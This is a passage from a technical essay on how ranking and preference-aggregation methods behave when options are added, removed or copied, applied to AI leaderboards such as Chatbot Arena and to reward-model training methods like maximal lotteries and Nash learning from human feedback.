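Y ranks above X, although X wins most of the battles between them. The fit matches only each model's total number of wins, and the 2,000 battles against Z largely determine those totals. Deleting Z leaves only the battles between X and Y, so X then ranks above Y.

Arena now reweights votes so that scores "remain unbiased" however often it shows each model, according to its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Reweighting the votes so that all three pairings count equally shrinks Y's lead from 0.53 to 0.07 (middle row of the table). Y still ranks first because, with equal weights, the fit ranks models by their Borda scores against the others in the data. Reweighting can correct for how often the site shows Z, but not for the effect of including Z.

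As with reward models, adding the third option, Z, would not change the order of X and Y if people's choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. In this example, the formula implies from the results against Z that Y should beat X 67 percent of the time, but Y wins only 45 percent. How much a leaderboard reorders therefore depends on how far real votes depart from the formula.

### Deleting a model from real data

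A site can remove a model in several ways. If it hides the model's name but keeps the votes, the other models stay in the same order. If it stops offering the model in battles but keeps the old votes, scores change only as new votes arrive. Deleting the model's votes and refitting the scores is the clearest test of menu independence. Oyarhoseini and colleagues did this for one competitor in each of seven datasets, including these six.

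| Dataset | Share of comparisons deleted | Competitors that moved | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places |
| WebDev Arena (building websites) | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places |
| MT-Bench (expert judges) | 30.3% | 0 | none |
| NBA basketball teams | 0.5% | 27 | 13 places |

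The Chatbot Arena result involved few pairs of models changing order. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse. It fell by 0.030, so about 29 of the 1,953 pairs among the remaining models (1.5 percent) changed order. A long leaderboard has many models with almost equal scores, so a small change can move one of them several places.

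Some of those 29 reversals may also be noise. The deletion removed about 3,600 votes, and losing that many at random would probably reorder a few close pairs. A fair baseline would be to delete the same number of randomly chosen votes from each remaining model's record, then refit. The difference between the two results would show how much of the reordering depends on the deleted model itself.

Across the datasets, the number of battles a model had fought best predicted how much removing it would matter, with a correlation of 0.41. This fits the example of X, Y and Z, where Z is so influential because most of the evidence about X and Y comes from Z.

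### Retired models and private variants

Models often leave the real arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million battles and 243 public models. They found that 205 of these models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.

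The site keeps a retired model's old votes, which can mislead if users start asking for different things. Singh and colleagues note that Russian prompts rose from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024. They simulated the effect of such a shift using four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90 percent of the time on the first task but only 20 percent on the second. Early battles mostly used the first task, and later ones mostly used the second. When the model that usually lost on the first task retired halfway through, the final order of the four models changed, because its opponent's early wins still counted and the two never met on the second task.

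The simulation uses made-up win rates, so it shows that retiring a model can change the order, but not how often this happens on the real site. Retiring a model also differs from deleting it, because retirement changes which votes the site collects.

Another simulation ran 2,000 battles among seven models of known skill. The fitted ranking was correct when any two models could meet, but it put four of the seven in the wrong place when each met only a few opponents. Here the results followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the errors came from too little evidence. More battles would fix them, provided that however the models are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Otherwise, the votes can't determine a finite score for every model.

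The dispute that attracted the most attention was about private testing. Companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names and publish only the score of the version they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Choosing the highest of several scores favors lucky ones, so the published score tends to be too high.

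Singh and colleagues disagree with LMArena about how much testing several variants raises the best score. In one place they say that testing 10 variants raised it by about 100 points in their simulation, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. The objection is right, because the best of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain in points depends on the size of the standard deviation. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

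Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer who can publish the higher score benefits from that noise until enough new votes arrive. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference, and LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps developers find their best version. However, the version arena voters like best may not be the best for other users.

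Under its April 2026 policy, the site now publishes a list of retired models and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model receives enough votes after release. Any developer may still test several variants. Private testing can mislead readers about a model's quality, but it isn't rank reversal, because the inflated score would be wrong even if no other model joined or left.

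### When two votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones and refitted the scores to check. Deleting two of the same 57,477 human votes was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, replacing GPT-4-0125-preview.

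In both deleted votes, GPT-4-1106-preview unexpectedly lost to a much lower-ranked model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Such votes have an unusually large effect because a vote pulls on a score in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction. The pull is 0.95 when a model with a 95 percent chance of winning loses, compared with 0.5 when it loses to an equal opponent.

Other datasets took more deletions.

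| Dataset | Votes deleted to change the top model |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 |

These numbers are upper limits, since a better search might find a smaller set. On the Chatbot Arena data, for example, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five deletions or three reversed votes.

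This result shows fragility rather than rank reversal, because the list of models stays the same and the top two were so close that almost any disturbance could swap them. More votes would usually settle which of the two should score higher. In the example of X, Y and Z, however, Y stays ahead of X even with unlimited votes, and removing Z puts X in the lead. A leaderboard could therefore have either problem without the other.

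Neither deleted vote compared the two GPT-4 models with each other, yet deleting them changed which came first. The pairwise form of Arrow's independence condition rules out this kind of influence.

Margins of error help separate fragile results from firm ones. Oyarhoseini and colleagues could swap the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena by deleting two votes. They had to delete 19 to make the lower-ranked model lead by more than the 95 percent margins of error. Those 19 votes are only 0.03 percent of the data, but they are the most damaging votes in the whole set. Deleting or reversing 30 random votes hardly affected the ranking.

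### Benchmarks that combine several metrics

Many leaderboards use test results instead of votes. Developers may care about accuracy, speed and answer length, and a benchmark that ranks models on all three has to combine them. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats each metric as a voter. It studies results from HELM, a public evaluation project, on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. These are the results for formal logic.

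| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter times and answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A majority vote across the three metrics therefore produces a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

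That count includes a subject if any three models form a cycle under any three of six metrics, so it doesn't mean that most rankings fail. When the researchers used only accuracy, time and length as metrics and tested 83 sets of three or more models in every subject, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 81 percent of cases.

Averaging each model's rank across the metrics avoids cycles but allows rank reversal, since it is a Borda count. For each subject, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models this way and then added another. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one pair among the original 15 changed order. In world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding it therefore lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank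 by one place without changing GPT-3.5's.

Majority voting between metrics can't reverse a pair in this way, though a new model can create a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking:

- The metrics' rankings are single-peaked along some line of models, such as from smallest to largest, and the number of metrics is odd.
- Any set of models splits into two groups that no metric mixes, so each metric ranks one group entirely above the other. Metrics may disagree about which group is better, but again their number must be odd.
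- No two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

A ranking can be consistent without any of these patterns. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tests, only 4 of 80 datasets fit any of them, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking and 61 had a Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other model head to head. When there is no Condorcet winner, Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group.

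How often the majority ranking is consistent depends heavily on the choice of metrics. It was consistent in 81 percent of cases with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, and in 99.9 percent with two accuracy metrics and one efficiency metric. The accuracy metrics differ only in details such as how much extra text they allow around the right answer, so two of them will nearly always agree and outvote the efficiency metric. The ranking in that case is consistent largely because accuracy is counted twice.

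Gordienko and colleagues credit Zhang and Hardt with identifying a trade-off between diversity and stability in benchmarks that combine many tasks. In the extreme case where every task ranks the models identically, a new model can't reverse any pair, but the extra tasks add nothing to the ranking. Users learn more about the models' different strengths when tasks rank them differently, but these tasks also create more ways for a new model to reorder the others.

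### Ratings that ignore copies

Developers can manipulate rankings based on average win rates. Huang and colleagues cite a finding by Perlitz and colleagues that a developer can raise a model's position on such a benchmark by entering many slightly weaker models. Each of these models plays the same role as the clumsy copy in the opening example.

In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, a rating method whose results don't change when exact copies of a model are added. It uses a game in which two players each choose a model, and the player whose model wins more votes gains the difference. The method looks for a mix of models that no other choice beats on average, and rates each model by how it does against that mix. If several mixes qualify, it takes the most evenly spread one. The original version used log-odds, but win rates make the arithmetic simpler, and with them the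 mix is a maximal lottery over models.

Suppose P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each by 60 to 40, and someone then adds an exact copy of P.

| | Average win rate without the copy | Average win rate with the copy | Nash rating, with or without the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Q | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| R | 50% | 53% | 50% |

Adding a copy of P moves R into first place on average win rate because R now has two opponents it usually beats. In the Nash mix, P and its copy split the one-third weight that P had before, so the ratings stay the same.

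The method also corrects the earlier example. X beats both Y and Z, so the mix consists entirely of X. The ratings are 50 percent for X, 45 for Y and 40 for Z. X stays ahead of Y whether or not Z is included.

However, the method ignores most of the evidence. For answers A, B and C in the opening example, it makes A the whole mix and gives B and C the same score of 40 percent, even though every annotator prefers B to C. A small change in preferences can also shift ratings sharply. Suppose A beats B by only 51 to 49 and C still gets 40 percent against A. If two in every hundred annotators switch from A to B, B becomes the whole mix and C's rating drops from 40 percent to zero, although nobody has changed their mind about C.

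Such jumps are a serious problem when votes are scarce. The 64 models in the Chatbot Arena data form 2,016 pairs, so the 57,477 votes average about 28 per pair, which gives each pair's win rate a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The Bradley-Terry model compensates for the scarce votes by assuming that results against one opponent carry over to others, but this assumption also allows adding or removing Z to reverse the order of X and Y.

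Nash averaging also doesn't guarantee that two chatbots will keep their order when others are added or removed. No method that follows the majority between two options can guarantee this, because majority preferences can form cycles. Nash averaging's guarantee covers only exact copies, and successive releases of a chatbot usually differ at least slightly.

A similar method can keep duplicate tasks from changing the ratings. It sets up a game in which one player chooses a model and the other chooses tasks to keep that model's score low. Each model's rating is its average score over the resulting mix of tasks. Suppose M scores 90 percent in math and 50 in writing, while N scores 60 and 80. Both average 70. Adding a copy of the math test would put M ahead by 77 to 67 on a plain average. In the game, the two math tests would split the weight of the original, so both models would stay at 70. But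 in this simple form, a broken test on which every model scores zero would get all the weight, and every model would be rated zero.

Researchers are still developing such methods. Gordienko and colleagues mention a 2025 framework by Lanctot and colleagues that combines game theory and voting theory to evaluate general-purpose AI agents.

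## Which training methods keep near-copies from changing the result?

Developers can make paraphrases almost harmless by giving less weight to responses that resemble many others. This is less effective against worse copies, such as the clumsy answer C. Training a model to produce output that no other response beats on average can protect against both, but a penalty for drifting from the original model weakens that protection. This kind of training also serves minorities less well.

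### Giving similar responses less weight

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define what protection against paraphrases would mean for a reward model. Training is **robust to approximate clones** if adding a response very close to an existing one hardly changes any score. Formally, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ > 0, there must be a distance ε > 0 such that, whenever a new response y′ lies within ε of an existing response y:

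- y and y′ get scores within δ of each other
- no existing response's score changes by more than δ

This requirement is stricter than Tideman's condition for voting, which protects only the winner. It assumes that win rates in the data match those in the population, because when data is scarce, comparisons involving a copy add useful evidence.

Near-copies can change the result of standard training. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with an example of three groups of annotators whose majority preferences form a cycle. Adding a copy of the response with the lowest Borda score changes which response has the highest score.

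Their remedy starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a network assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. This turns each response into a point in space. A response's weight, w, is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response. Training then multiplies the loss on each pair by the weights of both responses, so the learned scores rank responses by a weighted win rate:

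weighted win rate of y = sum over responses z of w(z) × P(y beats z)

This is the Borda score for a comparison pool in which each response's share is its weight.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with responses at three corners of a square, then add a near-copy of the response at (1, 1).

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
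| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| Copy at (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The copy takes nearly all its weight from the response it resembles. Together the two have 0.42, a little more than the original had alone, and this total approaches 0.375 as the copy moves closer. The original keeps very little because it is in a corner, with the copy between it and most of the square. If annotators regard the two as equivalent, it makes no difference which of them has the weight.

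Another experiment tested the method on text. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, then played annotators with different tastes. Forty percent of the annotators preferred romance, then art, then food; 30 percent preferred food, then romance, then art; and 30 percent preferred art, then food, then romance. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons used these three topics. A second dataset of the same size added "restaurants", a near-copy of food.

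Under standard training, the topic with the highest average score changed from romance to art. Under weighted training, the scores of all three topics stayed roughly the same. The arithmetic is easy to follow if we assume that each annotator sticks to its ranking and treats restaurants as food:

| Topic | Average win rate, three topics | With restaurants added | With food and restaurants sharing one topic's weight |
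|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 53% | 50% | 53% |
| Art | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Food | 47% | 48% | 47% |

With a near-copy of food in the set, art's 70 to 30 win over food counts twice, and so does romance's 60 to 40 loss to food.

This study shows that the problem occurs, and the remedy works, in neural networks trained on real text. It doesn't show how often either matters, because it used simulated annotators, a single question and a population whose preferences form a cycle. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" might not divide so neatly by topic.

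The weights also depend on how the whole space is defined. The main test used a cube with 1,500 dimensions, and many points in it don't correspond to any sensible description of Paris. Romance also ranked first when the researchers used a narrower space around the actual responses. But as Halpern and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen embedding and measure of distance. If an embedding puts "take ibuprofen" close to "don't take ibuprofen", the method will treat them as near-copies even though they give opposite advice.

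### Why weighting may not help with the clumsy answer

In the running example, 60 annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Suppose the embedding puts the two cautious answers, B and C, close together and far from A. A might then get half the weight, with B and C getting a quarter each. The weighted win rates would be 0.55 for A and 0.575 for B, so B would still come first. A regains the lead only if C's weight falls below one fifth. Whether it does depends on exactly where the embedding places B and C, since neighbors can split their weight unevenly, as the square shows.

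This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that annotators value nearly identical responses nearly equally. Everyone prefers B to C, so the two aren't approximate clones in that sense, however similar their wording. Weighting does keep the number of clumsy drafts from affecting the result, because ten drafts in the same small region would get about as much total weight as one.

Merging B and C into a single "cautious" option would restore A's lead, and the developer could still rank B above C within the group. But a good answer can lose because it is grouped with a worse one. If 55 percent of people preferred B to A but only 20 percent preferred C to A, an equal mixture of B and C would win only 37.5 percent of its comparisons with A, so the merged option would lose even though B alone would win.

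Merging exact copies is safer than merging paraphrases, and Procaccia and colleagues note that it is enough to make standard training ignore the copies. Merging paraphrases requires someone to choose a cutoff for similarity, and a small difference in wording near that cutoff can decide whether a paraphrase counts as a new response or adds nothing. Weighting responses instead of merging them avoids this jump because the weights change gradually.

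Developers can also balance the pool before collecting any labels, by sorting drafts into groups and sampling equally from each. With unlimited data, this gives the same ranking as applying the equivalent weights afterwards, but when data are limited it makes better use of annotators' time. If nine drafts in ten are cautious and the rest are direct, only 18 percent of random pairs compare a cautious answer with a direct one. Sampling the two types equally raises that to 50 percent. Weighting is more useful for data that already exist, though it makes the result depend heavily on the few comparisons with rare responses.

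Grouping also helps when comparisons are scarce. The theorem assumes many comparisons for every pair, but in real training data a new response often appears in only one. Procaccia and colleagues suggest treating each group as one option, so that each option appears in more comparisons.

All these methods still rank by an average over some pool. They use a pool that somebody chose instead of whatever a language model happened to produce, which is an improvement. But Chen and colleagues proved that no fixed pool puts the majority's favorite first for every set of preferences.

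### Looking for a lottery that nothing beats

Another approach does without a pool. It applies the game behind Nash averaging to responses instead of models. Each player chooses a lottery over responses and draws one response from it, and a random annotator picks the better of the two. The margin between two responses is

M(x, y) = P(x beats y) − P(y beats x)

A **maximal lottery** is one that no other lottery beats on average. Any other lottery's result against it is an average of the results for that lottery's individual responses, so it is enough to check that no single response beats the maximal lottery.

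In the running example, the maximal lottery is A every time, with or without C, because A beats both of the others.

To test whether adding a response z to a menu S matters, take a maximal lottery p over S. Nothing in S beats p on average, so p is still maximal over the larger menu exactly when z doesn't beat it on average either.

A worse copy therefore can't displace the lottery p. If everyone prefers B to C, then anyone who prefers C to some other response also prefers B to that response. So C does no better than B against any lottery. Since B doesn't beat p, neither does C. This rules out the manipulation that works against Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs and the Schulze method.

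In a maximal lottery, as in Nash averaging, an option and its exact copies split the probability the option would have had alone. With the Paris annotators, the maximal lottery gives romance 40 percent, food 40 percent and art 20 percent. If we add restaurants as an exact copy of food, the two split food's 40 percent, and romance and art keep their shares.

The lottery is still not fully menu-independent. Removing a response that has no chance of being chosen doesn't change the other responses' shares, but removing one that has some chance can. Without art, food beats romance by 60 to 40, so food's share rises from 40 percent to 100 and romance's falls to zero.

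*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* cites a stronger argument for the rule, a theorem by Brandl and Brandt. Under certain assumptions about how people compare lotteries, choosing maximal lotteries is the only method that treats everyone equally and meets versions of Arrow's independence and unanimity conditions. This is compatible with Arrow's theorem because the group's preferences between lotteries don't have to be transitive, as long as there is a lottery that no other lottery beats.

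### Training a model against its own output

Linear programming can find the maximal lottery for a short list of options, but a chatbot has far too many possible responses for that. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, instead trains the language model toward the lottery. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how many people would prefer the first.

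*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tests a version in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's score is its average win rate against the others. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, and the process repeats. As with the group win rates discussed earlier, C stops helping B once the model rarely writes C. At the end, the method averages the models from all the rounds, because when preferences form a cycle, any single round's model may favor one response too much.

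The paper proves that the goal of Nash learning is the maximal lottery when there is no penalty for drifting from the original model. The proof assumes that people choose at random when they have no preference between responses. Position bias breaks that assumption, so the developer has to vary the order in which responses appear.

In the paper's experiment, which matches the running example, three fifths of a simulated population rank the colors blue, red, green, and two fifths rank them red, green, blue. The researchers trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 comparisons from this population. When the comparisons included only red and blue, standard training made the model answer "blue" almost every time. When they also included green, it answered "red" almost every time. The lottery method kept the answer at "blue" in both cases. When preferences formed an evenly balanced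 cycle, the lottery method produced each color about a third of the time, while standard training made the model favor one arbitrary color.

These one-word answers test the theory under nearly ideal conditions. The lottery method got its win rates directly from the data, so it didn't have to learn to predict preferences between unfamiliar responses. Neither method penalized the model for drifting from its original version, though real training usually does.

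The penalty makes a difference. With it, Nash learning aims for a model that satisfies

new probability of y ∝ original probability of y × e^(β × win rate of y against the new model)

where β is again larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the original model writes A 30 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 40 percent. At β = 2, the trained model writes B 38 percent of the time and A 36 percent, because it still writes C too often. At β = 10, it writes A 62 percent of the time, B 31 percent and C 6 percent. A takes the lead once β exceeds about 3.3. By contrast, a standard reward model trained on the original model's output would put B first however weak the penalty was.

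### How much average satisfaction can each method lose?

Resisting copies would be a poor bargain if it led to answers that people value much less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad the loss can be. They assume that each user values every response at some number u between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability

σ(s × (u(x) − u(y)))

where s measures how reliably people choose what they value more. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect.

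With enough data, the maximal lottery's distortion is at most

D = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

If people choose the worst possible response over the best possible one 1 percent of the time, s is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34. The lottery's average is then at least 43 percent of the best achievable average.

The proof uses the lottery's defining property, which is that no rival lottery wins more than half its comparisons against it on average. This includes the lottery with the highest average value. How far ahead in value a rival can still be depends on how differences in value affect win rates. Small differences change win rates by up to s/4 per unit of value, while a difference of a full unit changes them by only σ(s) − 1/2. A rival with a few intense supporters therefore gains less in win rate per unit of value than one with many mild supporters, by a factor of at most D, the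 ratio of these two rates.

Ranking by Borda score has a weaker guarantee. Without a penalty for drift, standard training's distortion can exceed D but not D², which is about 5.5 in this example. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a construction that depends on one very common response, and they note that many copies of that response would have the same effect.

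In an example with s = 4.6, 96 percent of users value response c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0. The other 4 percent value b at 1 and the rest at 0. On average, users value a about five times as much as b, and a wins about 70 percent of comparisons between the two. But b does slightly better against c, winning 4.9 percent of comparisons to a's 4.6 percent. If c is more than about 125 times as common in the pool as either a or b, the reward model ranks b above a. If the original model also almost never writes c, and the penalty keeps it that way, standard training pushes the model toward b, which only 4 percent of users value. In the same case, Nash learning favors a because it uses the direct comparison between a and b.

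This case is extreme because the pool is full of a response that the original model almost never writes, whereas developers usually draw the pool from the model they are training or one like it. Gölz and colleagues leave open how standard training performs when the pool and the original model match. Halpern and colleagues list a 2026 reply subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

### Who loses under a lottery

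The maximal lottery doesn't directly account for how strongly people feel. With the fixed ratings used earlier, B has the higher total, but the lottery picks A every time.

Gölz and colleagues answer that comparisons often don't contain the missing information. Suppose 2.3 percent of users value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and the others at 0.01. With s = 4.6, every pair of responses splits evenly. The special response is worth 2.34 times as much as any other on average, but if each user makes only one comparison, no method can identify it. With many responses to choose from, every method therefore has a worst-case distortion of at least D, and the maximal lottery's is no higher. This supports the lottery only relative to other methods that use the same data. Collecting ratings or several comparisons from each person could still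 reveal more.

In the running example, the 40 annotators who want caution are a minority and never get a cautious answer. The guarantee on average value doesn't help them, because it averages over the whole population. One alternative is to pick a person at random and give that person's favorite response. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* likens this to what language models do before this kind of training. The model would write A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, whether or not C existed, and copies would only divide their original's share. But many users would get an answer meant for somebody else, and a compromise that everyone ranks second would never appear.

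Giving each group its own answer would be better. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose a method that does this when the system has information about the user, for instance from saved settings or earlier chats. The developer names the groups in advance, and they may overlap. The training aims for a single policy that no fixed lottery beats by much, on average, within any group. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-off group, the best fixed lottery for that group was worth 1.08 times as much as the new method's policy, compared with 1.28 times for ordinary Nash learning. The gain depends on information that predicts what people want. If nothing distinguishes the 60 annotators from the 40, the system has to treat them alike.

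People also worry about random answers, since someone who asks whether to take ibuprofen shouldn't get advice that depends on a coin toss. The lottery is random only when no single response beats all the others, but that may be the usual case when there are a huge number of possible responses. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* defends the lottery on the grounds that it stays within the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside the group. If that group consists of good summaries of the French Revolution, it hardly matters which one a user gets. This defense is much weaker if the group contains conflicting medical advice, and a developer might then prefer a fixed answer that explains the disagreement.

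Halpern and colleagues warn that an approximate clone can change the maximal lottery, however close the copy is. Suppose annotators split 50-50 between A and B, so any mixture of the two is maximal. Now add a paraphrase of B that 50.1 percent prefer to A and 50.1 percent prefer to B. The only maximal lottery now selects the paraphrase every time, so A's share could drop from half to nothing.

Such jumps between different answers require a tie or near-tie. If there is only one maximal lottery before a paraphrase is added, a close enough paraphrase can take over the original's probability but can hardly change their combined probability. In the running example, a paraphrase of B would still lose to A by about 60 to 40 and get zero probability.

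Even without copies, a slight change in who is voting can move the whole lottery when there is a near-tie. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) responds by choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible populations. The penalty in Nash learning also makes these shifts smaller. Unless β is very large, a change of a tenth of a percentage point in a win rate barely changes how often the model writes a response. But the same penalty also keeps clumsy drafts like C in the model's output, so a developer has to compromise.

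## Should the learner take the set of options into account?

A learner should take the set of options into account when it interprets people's choices, because the same choice can mean different things when the alternatives differ. It is much less clear that a trained model should do so when it makes its own choices. A chatbot that writes a single answer doesn't give its user a set of options. When a system does choose from a list, whoever writes the list can steer the choice by adding or removing options.

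The reward models discussed so far give each response a single score, fitted to comparisons from many menus, so the score averages over the menus' effects. A reward model could instead let a response's score depend on the menu.

### Letting options change each other's scores

*Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2019) proposes a context-dependent model, in which each other option on the menu raises or lowers an option's score. A fully general model, which gives each option a separate score on each menu, can describe any pattern of choices. Each of those scores can be split into a basic score for the option, an adjustment for each other option on the menu, a further adjustment for each pair of others, and so on. The context-dependent model keeps only the basic scores and the adjustments for single options. For ten options, it has 89 free parameters,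 compared with 9 in Luce's model and 4,097 in the fully general one.

The basic scores can be absorbed into the adjustments, so the formula needs only u(x, z), the effect of option z on option x. If S is the menu, then

U(x) = sum of u(x, z) over every other option z in S

P(x chosen from S) = e^(U(x)) / (sum of e^(U(y)) over every y in S)

An example from the paper, with rounded numbers, shows how this can reverse a preference.

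| | Effect of X | Effect of Y | Effect of Z | Total, X and Y only | Total, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Y | 2.8 | – | −3.5 | 2.8 | −0.7 |
| Z | 2.8 | −3.5 | – | – | −0.7 |

When X and Y are the only options, people choose Y 89 percent of the time. When Z is added, they choose X 80 percent of the time and Y only 10 percent, because Y and Z sharply lower each other's scores.

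Luce's model is the special case in which each option z lowers all the others by the same amount, v(z). Then U(x) equals v(x) minus the sum of v over the whole menu. That sum is the same for every option, so it cancels, and the probability of choosing x is e^(v(x)) divided by the sum of e^(v(y)) over the menu.

The context-dependent model can also fit the choices of the 100 annotators in the running example, which Bradley-Terry could not. It keeps A 0.41 ahead of B with or without C. It fits the fact that 40 annotators prefer C to A but nobody picks C from all three by giving B a strong negative effect on C. The model picks the right winner, but this effect isn't real, because the annotators disagree with each other and none of them changes their mind when B appears. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the set of options influenced anyone.

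The best real evidence comes from Seshadri and colleagues, who used surveys of 5,029 commuting trips and 3,157 shopping trips around San Francisco. The surveys recorded both the transport available and the traveler's choice. If Luce's condition held, departures as large as those they found would arise by chance about one time in ten million. Their model predicted held-out trips better than Luce's formula and better than mixtures of several Luce models. A compressed version predicted best. It describes each option with two short lists of numbers, one for how it affects other options and one for how they affect it. But the same caution applies here, because nobody assigned these menus at random. People who can drive to work may differ from those who can't in income or in where they live, so part of the apparent effect of having driving as an option may come from differences between people.

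A developer would also need new data, because most chatbot comparisons are pairs, and Seshadri and colleagues prove that menus of a single size can't determine the effects. If we add the same amount to X's effect on Y and to Y's effect on X, every pairwise prediction stays the same, but predictions for larger menus change. The correlated reward models discussed earlier need sets of three for a similar reason.

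### When people have no view

*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) derives menu dependence from a different assumption, that a person may have no view on how some options compare. Suppose an annotator thinks the cautious answer B is better than its clumsy version C, but has no view on how the direct answer A compares with either. In the simplest version of the model, an annotator who must give a complete ranking picks at random among the rankings that fit their views.

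When A and B are the only options, A comes first half the time. When C is added, three rankings place B above C: ABC, BAC and BCA. If these are equally likely, B comes first in two of the three, so adding C raises B's chance of coming first from 50 to 67 percent. This looks just like an attraction effect, although adding C hasn't changed the annotator's views or made B look any better.

The full model gives each option several hidden scores and ranks x above y only if x is higher on all of them. With a single hidden score, it reduces to the Plackett-Luce model. Li and colleagues tested it on 1,380 comparisons of short sounds by 46 listeners, about 80 percent of whom gave at least one cycle. On WAIC, a measure of expected prediction error where lower is better, their model scored 1,594 and a mixture of Plackett-Luce models scored 2,047. The mixture was a weak baseline, since random guessing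 would score about 1,913 on the usual scale. The result supports letting the model leave some pairs unranked, but it doesn't show what happens when a third option is added, because listeners only compared sounds in pairs.

### Inferring goals from what people do

Before chatbots became common, robotics researchers already had to deal with how the set of options affects learning. When a robot learns by watching someone carry a mug across a room, it has to consider which other paths the person could have taken. The standard method applied Luce's formula to paths, so it mishandled nearly identical paths.

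Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed dividing each path's weight by the number of similar paths:

P(x) ∝ e^(r(x)) / (sum of s(x, z) over every path z)

Here r is the path's reward and s measures how similar two paths are. The sum includes x itself, so each of three nearly identical paths gets about a third of the weight it would get without the other two.

An online experiment tested this with a map that showed one route to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. People chose the left route 47.5 percent of the time. A second group saw two more routes on the right, and 41 percent of them went left. For that group, Luce's formula predicted 23 percent and LESS predicted 47.5 percent. The group had only 37 people, so the margin of error is about 16 points. The result fits LESS and narrowly rules out Luce's prediction.

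LESS had more mixed results at inferring goals. A robot arm can't consider every possible path, so it samples some, and what it infers can change with the sample. When the robot learned from one demonstration at a time, LESS generally made its inferences steadier across samples in two of three tasks. When it learned from 12 people's demonstrations together, the standard formula gave steadier inferences.

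LESS also counts a bad copy as fully as a good one, provided the two are similar enough. Suppose A and B are equally good and C is a version of B so poor that nobody would choose it. The models then disagree even about the direction of C's effect:

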